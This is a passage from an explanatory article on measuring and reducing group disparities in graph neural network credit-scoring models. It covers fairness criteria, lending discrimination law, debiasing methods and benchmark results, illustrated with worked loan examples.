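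| Steps included | Fairness visibility, group 1 | Fairness visibility, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 0% |
| Approval rate | 67% | 0% |

Masrour and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in any connected network where the lender approves some reliable and some unreliable people. As the neighbourhood grows, each group's visibility approaches its approval rate. Eventually every refused person can find an approved person with the same label, so only approved people still have a value of 1. Demographic parity therefore holds exactly when visibility parity holds for every sufficiently large neighbourhood.

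Masrour and colleagues recommend larger neighbourhoods because small ones can mislead. But with a large enough neighbourhood, the criterion becomes demographic parity and ignores the network. At intermediate sizes, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of distance. At two steps, the example satisfies visibility parity even though its ΔDP is 67 points.

The same reversal appeared in real decisions on 2,212 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference. Two papers were neighbours if they shared an author or if their authors had worked together, and a paper's true label was whether its average review score passed a threshold. The conference accepted 39% of papers with a famous author and 30% of the rest. With one-step neighbourhoods, though, most papers by famous authors had a perception value of 0 and most other papers had a value of 1. Famous authors' papers had more neighbours,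 so a rejected one was more likely to have an accepted neighbour for comparison. The order reversed when larger neighbourhoods were used.

That reversal does not prove that the conference favoured famous authors, because 39% of their papers had passing review scores, compared with 31% of the others. Most of the gap in acceptance reflects this difference in scores, which demographic parity ignores.

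A lender could also improve perception by treating people worse, since refusing everyone would give everyone a value of 1. Another weakness is that the formula divides by zero for Eva, because none of her neighbours will repay and her comparison group is therefore empty. If an empty group is treated as having no approvals, the measure would count her refusal as fair.

### Changing a person's own group

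Counterfactual fairness compares a person with a hypothetical version of that person who belongs to another group. For NIFTY, the bias-reduction method mentioned earlier, Agarwal and colleagues define it to mean that flipping only a node's own sensitive attribute does not change the node's representation. They report the percentage of test nodes whose predicted label changes after the flip.

For a GCN, flipping gender changed 21.4% of predictions on German, flipping race changed 9.0% on Bail, and flipping age changed 2.0% on Credit. NIFTY reduced these figures to about 1% or less. However, a model that passes this test can still approve groups at different rates. When Agarwal and colleagues added NIFTY to GraphSAGE on Bail, the share of changed predictions fell from 6.4% to 0.5%, but the gap in approval rates (ΔDP) rose from 1.8 to 6.4 points.

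Any model that does not receive the sensitive attribute passes the test automatically, because there is nothing to flip. The test also does not flip the friends' attributes, so a model that used the friends' group but not the applicant's own, like the one in this section's first example, would score zero.

When sensitive homophily is high, as in Pokec-n, flipping one user's region while keeping the same contacts creates a user unlike almost everyone in the training data, so the model's prediction for that user may be unreliable.

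### Changing the neighbours' group too

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, object that the race of an applicant's close contacts can also affect a loan decision. They add that race can influence where people live and whom they know, so features and edges should not stay fixed when race changes. Their criterion, graph counterfactual fairness, requires a node's representation to have the same distribution no matter which groups it and the other nodes belong to.

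In the savings example, the average is +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 2, and a tabular model approves anyone above 0. For a member of group 2 with savings of −0.5, the NIFTY test keeps savings at −0.5, so the model still refuses them and passes. For real data, Ma and colleagues estimate the hypothetical features by adding the difference between the group means. This raises the person's savings to 1.5, so the model approves them. Under this method, the decisions of 38% of people would change. This share equals the model's ΔDP because the method treats the whole difference between the means as an effect of group membership.

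A network of *n* nodes has 2ⁿ possible assignments to two groups, so Ma and colleagues check only a few. They put none, half or all of the nodes in one group, generate new features and edges to match, and report the average share of predictions that change. The table gives their results on a synthetic network of 2,000 nodes, where they knew the true causal model. GEAR, their own method, trains a model to give each node similar representations across hypothetical versions of its neighbourhood.

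| Method | Predictions that change | ΔDP (points) | ΔEO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 10.1% | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| FairGNN | 67.8% | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| GEAR | 0.2% | 6.4 | 5.2 |

FairGNN had the smallest group gaps but changed two thirds of its predictions in the counterfactual test. GEAR passed that test, but its group gaps were about the same as an ordinary GCN's. An auditor who used only one of these measures would choose the model that does worse on the other.

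The labels in this network depend partly on the groups of each node's neighbours, so a classifier that always predicted the right label would fail the counterfactual test. Such a classifier would also fail demographic parity when base rates differ between groups.

The results on real data are weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues did not know the true causal model for Bail or Credit, so they fitted a simple one and used it to generate the hypothetical people. They report that other causal models gave generally consistent results. But the edges in both datasets join people with similar records, so these tests provide little evidence about friendship networks. Their method also assumes that nothing in the model causes the sensitive attribute. This is plausible for race, but not for the region where a Pokec user lives, since people move for work or money.

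### Changing everyone's group at once

Demographic parity compares two groups as they are, with whatever neighbours they have. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, instead compare two hypothetical worlds. In one, all applicants and neighbours belong to group 1, and in the other they all belong to group 2. The causal gap is the difference between the approval rates in the two worlds.

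The two measures can differ widely, as they do in the earlier model that averages the savings of ten contacts. If everyone is in group 1, all ten contacts come from a population with a mean of +1. The average then has a standard deviation of 2/√10 = 0.63, and the lender approves 94% of people. If everyone is in group 2, it approves 6%. The causal gap, calculated from the unrounded rates, is 89 points whatever the real pattern of contacts.

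| Share of contacts from own group | ΔDP (points) | Causal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 89 |
| 0.6 | 22 | 89 |
| 0.9 | 77 | 89 |

When contacts are evenly mixed, ΔDP is zero, although the contacts' groups matter as much as ever.

Dai and colleagues found similar differences for an ordinary GCN. They used the Credit and German datasets, along with two semi-synthetic datasets that they built from credit records so that they could calculate the true causal gap.

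| Dataset | ΔDP | Causal gap, estimated | Causal gap, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-synthetic D1 | 5.8 | 17.9 | 19.6 |
| Semi-synthetic D2 | 8.3 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| Credit | 2.0 | 7.1 | unknown |
| German | 7.7 | 60.8 | unknown |

Reducing ΔDP sometimes widened the causal gap. On D1, a GCN trained to equalise approval rates had a ΔDP of 0.7 points but a true causal gap of 42.2, more than twice that of the ordinary GCN.

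Dai and colleagues estimate the gap in four steps:

1. Train a graph model to summarise the groups of the people around each person.
2. Train a second model to capture whatever this summary does not explain about the person's features.
3. Put everyone in group 1, recompute the summaries and rebuild the features, then do the same for group 2.
4. Run the classifier on both versions and compare the approval rates.

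This works under two conditions. Decomposability means that neighbours' groups affect a person's features only through such a summary, and that the summary affects everyone in the same way. Graph independence means that the unmeasured causes of a person's features are unrelated to the person's position in the network. An unrecorded family business would violate graph independence if it raised someone's savings and brought them more contacts. Dai and colleagues prove that one then cannot, in general, determine the causal gap from the data. When they violated the conditions in a simulation, the estimate's error rose from 0.8 points to 5.9, and to 11.4 with a stronger violation.

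A lender also has to know the causal diagram in advance, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge is often impossible. On the real datasets, they scored every method with their own estimator, which their bias-reduction method also trains against, so its nearly zero gaps there are not independent evidence that it works. Their German results need extra caution, because the GCN's causal gap had a standard deviation of 26 points across runs. The GCN's accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 71.5% in Qian and colleagues' experiments, so the two tasks cannot be the same.

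### Whether anyone can "set" race or gender

All of these tests depend on imagining people in a different group, but they differ in how much else changes. The NIFTY test changes only a person's recorded group. Ma and colleagues' test also changes everything that the causal model treats as a result of the group, including income and friends. Dai and colleagues' test changes a whole society. Nobody can run the last two as experiments, so their results depend on which differences between groups the researcher counts as effects of group membership.

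The test that changes one entry is the easiest to define but produces the least realistic people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes*, point out that changing someone's race but not their income or postcode can create a person who is unlikely to exist, because these features are often correlated. Their method instead matches each node with other real nodes that have the same label and a similar representation but differ in a stand-in for the sensitive attribute, which an encoder derives from the other features and the edges.

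Matching people with real people avoids comparisons with people who could not exist, but the choice of match determines what the test can find. A graph model's representations already include the contacts' records, so people matched on those representations will often have similar contacts, and the comparison may miss a penalty based on who someone's friends are. Zhang and colleagues raise the same problem for individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. They say it is unclear whether nodes should be matched on their own attributes, their place in the network or both.

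A narrower test is often more useful for a lender. The lender changes the group recorded for applicants' contacts, keeps everything else the same and counts the decisions that change. This only shows whether the model uses the contacts' group directly, but it doesn't require a causal model and the result is easy to interpret.

### What the law says about associates

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, religion, sex and age. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.2*, the ban also covers the characteristics of people an applicant associates with. A lender may not, for example, treat an applicant worse because of their personal or business dealings with members of a certain religion, or because of the race of the people living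 near the house that secures the loan.

The commentary also bars credit scoring systems from using any of these characteristics except age as a variable. A graph model that received race as a feature would break this rule, and message passing would also bring in the contacts' race. Deleting the race column removes both the applicant's race and the contacts' race, but the neighbours' other features can still reveal the applicant's group.

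Contacts' payment records are a harder case, because they do not include race. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which applicants could challenge a neutral practice that harmed one group disproportionately without a good business reason. A final rule that the CFPB published in April 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, removed the test. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. The rule did not change the comment on associates.

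A lender that trains a graph model on payment records without such intention is therefore probably safe under the new text, even if the model has a large ΔDP. Housing loans may be different, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act allows claims based on effects. The new rule also may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes on 29 October 2026, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case.

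The EU's Court of Justice has also extended protection to people associated with a protected group. In *Coleman* (2008), a legal secretary claimed that her employer had treated her worse because her son was disabled. The court ruled that the ban on direct discrimination in employment is not limited to people who are themselves disabled. *CHEZ* (2015) concerned an electricity company that mounted meters at least six metres up in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, far higher than elsewhere. A non-Roma shopkeeper there complained, and the court held that EU race equality law could protect her too.

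*CHEZ* is the closer parallel to a graph model, because the shopkeeper was disadvantaged by who her neighbours were. The ruling covers both openly worse treatment and a "particular disadvantage" caused by a neutral practice, so a European lender has more reason than an American one to examine the effects of using contacts' records.

### When contacts help

Leaving contacts out also disadvantages people with little or no credit history. For them, as for Ant Financial's new users, contacts may be the best evidence a lender has.

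Suppose 100 applicants have no credit history, 60 of them will repay, and the lender approves only people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Judged on their own records, all of them have a 60% chance, so the lender refuses everyone. Now suppose 50 of them have mostly reliable contacts, and 42 of those 50 will repay. Their chance is 84%, so a model that uses contacts approves them. The other 50 have a 36% chance and are still refused. Using contacts gives loans to 50 more people, of whom 42 will repay and 8 will default, and nobody loses a loan.

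Eva's situation is the reverse, because counting her contacts lost her the loan. A lender could treat the two cases differently by letting contacts raise a score but never lower it. If it gave each of the five original applicants the higher of their own-record score and their two-layer score, Eva would keep her 4 and get the loan, and David would still have 1.8, below the cut-off of 3.

This rule can still widen the gap between groups. Suppose each group has 100 applicants with no history, and 70 in group 1 but only 30 in group 2 have mostly reliable contacts. The rule raises the approval rates from 0% in both groups to 70% and 30%, so ΔDP goes from zero to 40 points. The lender could restore parity by ignoring contacts again, but it would then also refuse the 30 people in group 2 whom the rule approves. Before removing the edges to close a gap, the lender should check whether the group with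 the lower approval rate would gain any loans.

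## Reducing the gap and checking that it worked

A lender that wants a smaller gap can edit its data before training, change how the model learns, or adjust the decisions of a finished model. Chen and colleagues sort methods for graph models into these three stages, which also apply to tabular models, and add a category for methods that combine stages. On a graph, the lender can also edit the edges, and some methods require group labels for an applicant's contacts as well as for the applicant.

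| What changes | Usual target | What it guarantees | Whose group the lender must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges or features, before training | Demographic parity | Nothing about decisions | Everyone in the training graph |
| Training, with an adversary | Demographic parity | A small ΔDP if no classifier can recover the group | Some people in the training graph |
| The averaging step | Demographic parity | Equal average representations | Everyone in the graph, including when the model makes decisions |
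| The cut-offs, after training | Demographic parity or equal opportunity | Equal rates among the people whose scores set the cut-offs | Each applicant, at the time of the decision |

### Editing the edges

FairDrop randomly removes edges during training, and removes same-group edges more often than others. This moves each neighbourhood towards an even mix of groups, which would bring ΔDP to zero in the savings example. But reaching an even mix can require removing most of a person's edges. Someone with nine contacts in their own group and one in the other would have to lose eight of the nine.

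Same-group edges can also carry information about the label. In the lender's graph of five applicants, four edges join people of the same group, and three of those join people who will both repay. Deleting all four leaves only the edge between Chloe and David, so label homophily falls from 60% to zero. The two-layer model then gives Chloe and David a score of 1, below the cut-off of 3. It scores Ana, Ben and Eva on their own records and approves them. ΔDP falls from 100 points to 17, and ΔEO from 100 to 33. But the model still makes one mistake in five, because it now refuses Chloe, who has the best record, instead of Eva.

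EDITS changes both features and edges to make the two groups' data more alike, and the lender can then train any graph model on the result. *FairProp* argues that such methods choose edits without regard to the prediction task, so the lender cannot control how much useful information they remove. In *FairSample*'s experiments, EDITS and two similar methods did poorly on both accuracy and fairness, possibly because they learn without labels.

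Instead of deleting same-group contacts, *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces each one with a person from the other group who has similar features, if there is one. In Pokec-n, where users have 16.5 contacts on average, this raised the average number of other-region contacts from 0.7 to 8.1. Together with an adversary, the method cut a GCN's ΔDP from 3.8 points to 0.7, while accuracy rose from 68.6% to 69.1%. After the swaps, the model averages the records of people the user may never have met, so the lender could no longer say it was using real contacts.

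Wo and colleagues also report that dropping edges and masking features both reduce accuracy. Their figures for these two strategies are identical to their results for the complete methods NIFTY and FairVGNN, which make other changes too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either strategy.

Lu and colleagues edit more selectively, changing only same-group edges that touch a well-connected person or form part of a triangle. Their model drops each of these edges with a probability of 10% to 30% and reduces the weight of those that remain to between 0.7 and 0.9. Even if every same-group edge qualified, a neighbourhood that was 90% same-group would still be 82% same-group by weight at the strongest setting. They also penalise the difference between the groups' average scores during training.

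None of these methods guarantees anything about decisions. If the lender edits only the training graph, the model will score real applicants using unedited neighbourhoods, and the gap may return. Editing the graph used for scoring as well usually requires knowing which groups new applicants and their contacts belong to.

### Training against an adversary

Dai and Wang's FairGNN trains the model against an adversary, a second network that tries to work out each person's group. It works as follows:

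1. A small graph model estimates the group of everyone who has not disclosed it.
2. The main model produces a representation and a prediction for each person.
3. The adversary tries to identify the person's group from the representation.
4. Training adjusts the main model to make its predictions more accurate and the adversary's guesses less accurate.

The lender needs to know which group some people belong to during training, but it doesn't need this information for anyone when it makes decisions. The method targets demographic parity, because if a representation contains no information about the group, predictions based on it cannot differ systematically between groups.

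The adversary's success rate also sets an upper limit on ΔDP. Suppose the groups are the same size, and someone who sees only the decisions guesses that approved people belong to the group with the higher approval rate and refused people to the other. These guesses are right 50% + ΔDP/2 of the time. So if the best possible adversary identifies 55% of people correctly, ΔDP is at most 10 points, whatever cut-off the lender uses.

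The limit does not hold for a weak adversary, and *FairProp* notes that training two networks against each other is often unstable. To check the result, the lender can freeze the finished model and train several new classifiers to recover the group from its representations. If any of them succeeds, the representations still contain group information that the original adversary missed.

Such an adversary can reduce accuracy when base rates differ between groups. In *EqGNN*, Singer and Radinsky argue that aiming for statistical parity makes predictions worse without ensuring fairness, and they design a graph model for equalised odds instead. Training for equalised odds requires true labels, so the model inherits any bias in them.

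### Changing the averaging step

The FMP model of Jiang and colleagues first averages over each person's contacts as usual, then pulls the groups' representations together by penalising the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. The calculation uses group membership, so the lender must know it whenever the model runs.

*FairProp* uses a simpler correction. It starts from APPNP, a graph model that first applies an MLP to each person's own record and then averages repeatedly over the network:

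H⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − γ) S H⁽ᵗ⁾ + γ H⁽⁰⁾.

H⁽⁰⁾ contains the MLP's output for everyone, S takes a weighted average over each person and their contacts, and γ is the share of the original output that each step keeps. After every step, FairProp moves each person's representation:

new representation = old representation + overall mean − mean of the person's group.

In the savings example at h = 0.9, the average savings of a person's contacts have a mean of +0.8 in group 1 and −0.8 in group 2, and the overall mean is 0. Shifting both group means to 0 changes a group 1 member's average from 1.2 to 0.4 and a group 2 member's average from −0.3 to 0.5.

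Correcting after every step gives a different result from correcting once at the end. Suppose γ is 0, the model averages twice, and a member of group 1 has only typical members of group 2 as contacts. Before any correction, this person ends up at −0.8. A single correction at the end subtracts the group 1 mean of 0.64, which leaves them at −1.44. Their value is lowered once because their contacts have low savings and again because they belong to group 1. If the model also corrects after the first step, their contacts' values move up to 0, so the person ends at 0. *FairProp* analyses a case with one feature and finds that a single correction at the end puts almost all the loss of useful information on the minority group.

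The table gives the average results over 20 runs, with accuracy in per cent and ΔDP in points.

| Dataset | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, FairProp | ΔDP, APPNP | ΔDP, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9 | 80.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Recidivism | 67.1 | 66.8 | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6 | 67.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | 67.7 | 67.3 | 6.6 | 0.2 |

The gap shrank by a factor of 5 to 33, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. The correction adds little computing time. When exact equality lowers accuracy too much, a relaxed version allows a small difference between the means.

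The guarantee covers only the groups' average representations, so decisions can still differ between groups, as they did on Recidivism. The main results do not include true or false positive rates, and *FairProp* leaves equal opportunity to future work. The lender also needs to know the group of every person in the graph, including contacts who never applied for a loan.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

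The lender can also change the cut-offs without changing the model. In the savings example at h = 0.9, the lender approves 89% of group 1 and 11% of group 2 with a single cut-off of 0. With cut-offs of +0.8 for group 1 and −0.8 for group 2, it approves 50% of each, so ΔDP is zero.

Choosing a separate cut-off for each group works the same way for a graph neural network as for a tabular model, because it needs only each person's score and group, whether or not contacts' records went into the score. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a survey, describes tabular methods that choose these cut-offs to balance accuracy against ΔDP.

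The drawback is that people with the same score can receive different decisions. In the example, 39% of group 1 lose their loans and 39% of group 2 gain one. A member of group 1 whose contacts average +0.7 is refused, while a member of group 2 whose contacts average −0.7 is approved.

Closing the gap can increase defaults, as with the earlier applicants whose calibrated scores are 0.9 or 0.15. In group 1, 60 of 100 people have the high score, compared with 20 of 100 in group 2. If the lender approves everyone with the high score, it makes 80 loans, 8 of which are expected to default, and ΔDP is 40 points. To reach parity with the same number of loans, it must approve 40 people in each group. It therefore refuses 20 high scorers in group 1 and approves 20 low scorers in group 2, which raises the expected number of defaults from 8 to 23.

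The 60 high scorers in group 1 all have the same score, so the lender has to choose 40 of them by lottery. *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) notes that this type of method may need random decisions. It also proves that the cut-offs may not move in a single direction as the lender tightens its limit on the gap, so someone could be refused when the limit is 10 points, approved when it is 5, and refused again when it is zero.

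Equal opportunity can be even more awkward to achieve. In this example, the lender approves 90% of reliable people in group 1 and 60% in group 2. It can close the gap by refusing 20 more people in group 1, 18 of whom would have repaid, but this gives nobody in group 2 a new loan. Raising group 2 to 90% would require lending to 60 of its low scorers, 51 of whom would default. One cut-off per group can equalise either the true or the false positive rates, but usually not both, so equalised odds generally also requires random decisions.

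Cut-offs for a graph model also go out of date when the network changes. If the lender uses the cut-offs of +0.8 and −0.8 in a city where h is 0.6, it approves 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 2. ΔDP is then 61 points in favour of group 2, whereas a single cut-off would give a gap of 22 points. For a tabular model that uses a person's own savings, cut-offs of +1 and −1 would give parity in both cities.

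The lender must know each applicant's group at the time of the decision, which is often impossible or illegal. US credit rules bar scoring systems from using race or sex as a variable, so cut-offs based on either would probably break those rules. One response is to estimate the group. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) shows that an inaccurate estimate generally cannot give exact fairness, but a calibrated one can be enough. If the estimates are calibrated, 70% of the people with an estimated 70% chance of belonging to group 2 do belong to it. Checking calibration requires a sample of people whose groups are known. On a graph, estimates based on contacts could be right on average but wrong for people whose contacts are mostly in the other group.

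Another approach uses the network instead of group data. *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (2023) changes as few decisions as possible while spreading positive ones more evenly through the graph. On PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, its measure of inequality fell from 0.85 to 0.04, but this required changing 32% of the labels. The experiment started from an extreme case in which only selected groups had positive labels, so a real lender might need fewer changes.

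Merchant and Castillo (2023) apply this kind of correction to graph models in *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*. Their PostProcess method adjusts a trained model's predictions, so a lender can use it without retraining.

### Results from common benchmarks

Most papers test their own method against others under their own settings. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead compared ten methods, seven of them designed for group fairness, on seven datasets. The table shows some of the results, with AUC in per cent followed by ΔDP in percentage points. FairWalk does not use people's features. It represents people by random paths through the network, chosen so that the groups appear more equally.

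| Dataset | GCN | FairGNN | EDITS | FairVGNN | FairWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 64.2 / 10.4 | 69.5 / 2.1 | out of memory | 71.2 / 6.3 | 64.9 / 0.6 |
| German | 67.4 / 32.4 | 52.9 / 14.2 | 60.0 / 0.2 | 65.5 / 3.1 | 54.1 / 3.4 |
| Credit | 62.6 / 20.6 | 56.7 / 2.5 | 61.1 / 10.7 | 68.8 / 9.9 | 55.5 / 6.2 |
| Recidivism | 84.6 / 8.5 | 92.9 / 7.5 | 92.3 / 7.4 | 84.7 / 6.5 | 72.1 / 4.7 |

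Every group fairness method built on a graph neural network had a smaller ΔDP than the plain GCN on every dataset where it ran. Some of the smallest gaps came from models that had learned little. For example, FairWalk's AUC on German was 54%, and random scores would give 50%. EDITS ran out of memory on four of the seven datasets, and only three of the seven group fairness methods could run on the largest, a network of about 130,000 researchers.

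Sasaki's October 2025 benchmark was less favourable. The table shows how often each method did better than a plain GCN when training stopped at the highest accuracy.

| Method | Datasets with a smaller ΔDP | Datasets with higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FairDrop | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| FairGNN | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Undersampling | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| FairSIN | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| NIFTY | 1 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
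| FairGB | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| BIND | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The methods reduced ΔDP in only 21 of 51 cases, and several mainly improved accuracy. On Wikidata, FairSIN raised accuracy from 67.1% to 73.0% but increased ΔDP from 2 points to 21. On YAGO, FairDrop cut ΔDP from 24.4 points to 12.5, but accuracy fell from 69.9% to 61.6%.

The benchmarks disagree partly because their plain GCN baselines differ. On Credit, the baseline's ΔDP was 20.6 points in Dong and colleagues' experiments and 3.8 in Sasaki's. A method that ended at 5 points would be a large improvement on the baseline in the first benchmark and worse than the baseline in the second.

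Sasaki also estimated how much of the variation in results came from the fairness method, the base model and the stopping rule.

| Type of dataset | Measure | Method | Base model | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs made from tables | ΔDP | 55.1% | 6.5% | 38.4% |
| Graphs made from tables | ΔEO | 12.3% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| Social networks | ΔDP | 84.4% | 0.9% | 14.7% |
| Social networks | ΔEO | 69.1% | 1.1% | 29.7% |
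| Knowledge graphs | ΔDP | 48.5% | 4.0% | 47.4% |
| Knowledge graphs | ΔEO | 48.3% | 2.3% | 49.5% |

On knowledge graphs, the stopping rule affected both gaps about as much as the method did. A lender comparing methods should therefore apply the same stopping rule to all of them and repeat the comparison with at least one other rule. The base model had little effect on the gaps in real networks, but it accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy on graphs made from tables.

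### Fair tabular methods against fair graph methods

Neither benchmark includes a tabular model with a fairness correction, although that is an obvious alternative for a lender. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* makes this comparison, testing nine of its own fair graph models alongside standard graph models, tabular models and fair versions of both.

Two of the tabular corrections, reweighting and the reject option, are simple. Reweighting gives each training record a weight so that group and label become unrelated. For the 200 applicants, each repayer would get a weight of 0.75 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 2, making the weighted repayment rate 45% in both groups. The reject option changes decisions near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group, so it needs the applicant's group at decision time, whereas reweighting needs it only in training.

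The table gives averages over all the datasets, with standard deviations. Distance to ideal combines the two measures as √((100 − accuracy)² + ΔDP²), so lower is better.

| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) | ΔDP (points) | Distance to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Graph | 66.4 ± 3.0 | 8.6 ± 12.6 | 36.2 |
| MLP | Tabular | 67.4 ± 5.6 | 8.5 ± 9.9 | 35.0 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Tabular | 70.0 ± 5.0 | 9.2 ± 7.1 | 31.9 |
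| FairGNN | Fair graph | 68.0 ± 2.2 | 5.2 ± 5.3 | 32.8 |
| Undersampling | Fair graph | 66.8 ± 2.7 | 3.7 ± 3.8 | 33.6 |
| Diag-FSF, the best of the new models | Fair graph | 70.2 ± 3.6 | 6.0 ± 5.3 | 30.7 |
| Reweighting | Fair tabular | 70.3 ± 4.5 | 5.2 ± 5.1 | 30.5 |
| Reject option | Fair tabular | 71.4 ± 3.1 | 8.9 ± 6.8 | 30.6 |

The paper's text ranks Diag-FSF first on distance to ideal, but in its table both reweighting and the reject option score slightly better. The differences are much smaller than the spread of the results, so the best tabular and graph methods appear to have performed about equally well. A correction designed for tables is not always enough, though. An MLP trained against an adversary had a ΔDP of 12.6 points, larger than the ordinary MLP's.

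The distance measure also gives little weight to fairness when accuracy is around 70%. Cutting ΔDP from 9 points to 5 improves the distance by about 0.9, roughly the same as raising accuracy by one point. This is partly why the reject option scores close to reweighting despite its larger gap. A lender that cared more about parity would rank them differently.

### Checking a claim of success

The first check is accuracy, because a model that makes the same prediction for everyone has a ΔDP of zero. In Sasaki's results, FairGNN had the smallest ΔDP on Wikidata, at 0.2 points, with an accuracy of 66.5%. But about 66.8% of the labelled people in Wikidata are politicians, so predicting "politician" for everyone would do slightly better. The plain GCN was only slightly more accurate than that, at 67.1%, so it had also learned little that affected its decisions. On Credit, all the methods that finished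 had accuracies between 78.0% and 78.6%, while predicting that nobody defaults would give 77.9%. Small differences in their gaps are therefore weak evidence of which method is fairer.

The size of the gap also needs to be compared with the difference in base rates. On Bail, the two racial groups have base rates of 41% and 34%, calculated from the dataset's counts, so a perfect classifier would have a ΔDP of 7.5 points. Sasaki's plain GCN had 91% accuracy and a ΔDP of 8.3 points. A method that brought ΔDP close to zero would mostly be removing a difference that was already in the labels.

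An auditor should then compare both true and false positive rates. Most published results give only the true positive gap, but the other can sometimes be estimated. In YAGO, 47% of non-Western people and 49% of Western people have the positive label. Because these base rates are almost equal, ΔDP is roughly the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, weighted by the shares of positive and negative labels. The plain GCN had a ΔDP of 24.4 points and a true positive gap of 33.3, so

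24.4 ≈ 0.48 × 33.3 + 0.52 × false positive gap,

which gives a false positive gap of about 16 points. This assumes that both gaps favour the same group, and the opposite assumption would imply an implausible gap of 78 points. FairDrop's figures imply a false positive gap of about 8 points, so it appears to have reduced both kinds of error gap. When base rates differ more, the auditor needs each group's counts of correct and incorrect predictions, and should ask for them before accepting a claim about equalised odds. The same counts, split by position in the network, would show whether the method had moved the disparity into one part of each group.

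The last comparison is with a tuned MLP, which can completely change the conclusion about a method. The table shows the FairProp results beside the MLP results of Qian and colleagues. The two studies used different settings and possibly different versions of the data, so only large differences mean much.

| Dataset | Accuracy, FairProp | Accuracy, MLP | ΔDP, FairProp | ΔDP, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
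| Credit | 80.8 | 76.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Recidivism | 66.8 | 88.1 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Pokec-z | 67.2 | 65.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Pokec-n | 67.3 | 67.4 | 0.2 | 6.6 |

The comparison supports FairProp on both Pokec networks, where it had a smaller gap and similar or better accuracy. On Recidivism, the MLP was 21 points more accurate than FairProp and had a smaller gap. FairProp's accuracy there was only about four points above the 62.4% a model would get by giving everyone the more common label. FairProp did reduce ΔDP fivefold, but from a base model that a lender would have little reason to use.

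The MLP should also get its own fairness correction, such as reweighting or, where the law allows, separate cut-offs. Otherwise the test compares a corrected graph model with an uncorrected tabular one. If the corrected MLP matches the corrected graph model on accuracy and on all the gaps, the lender does not need to use its applicants' contacts.
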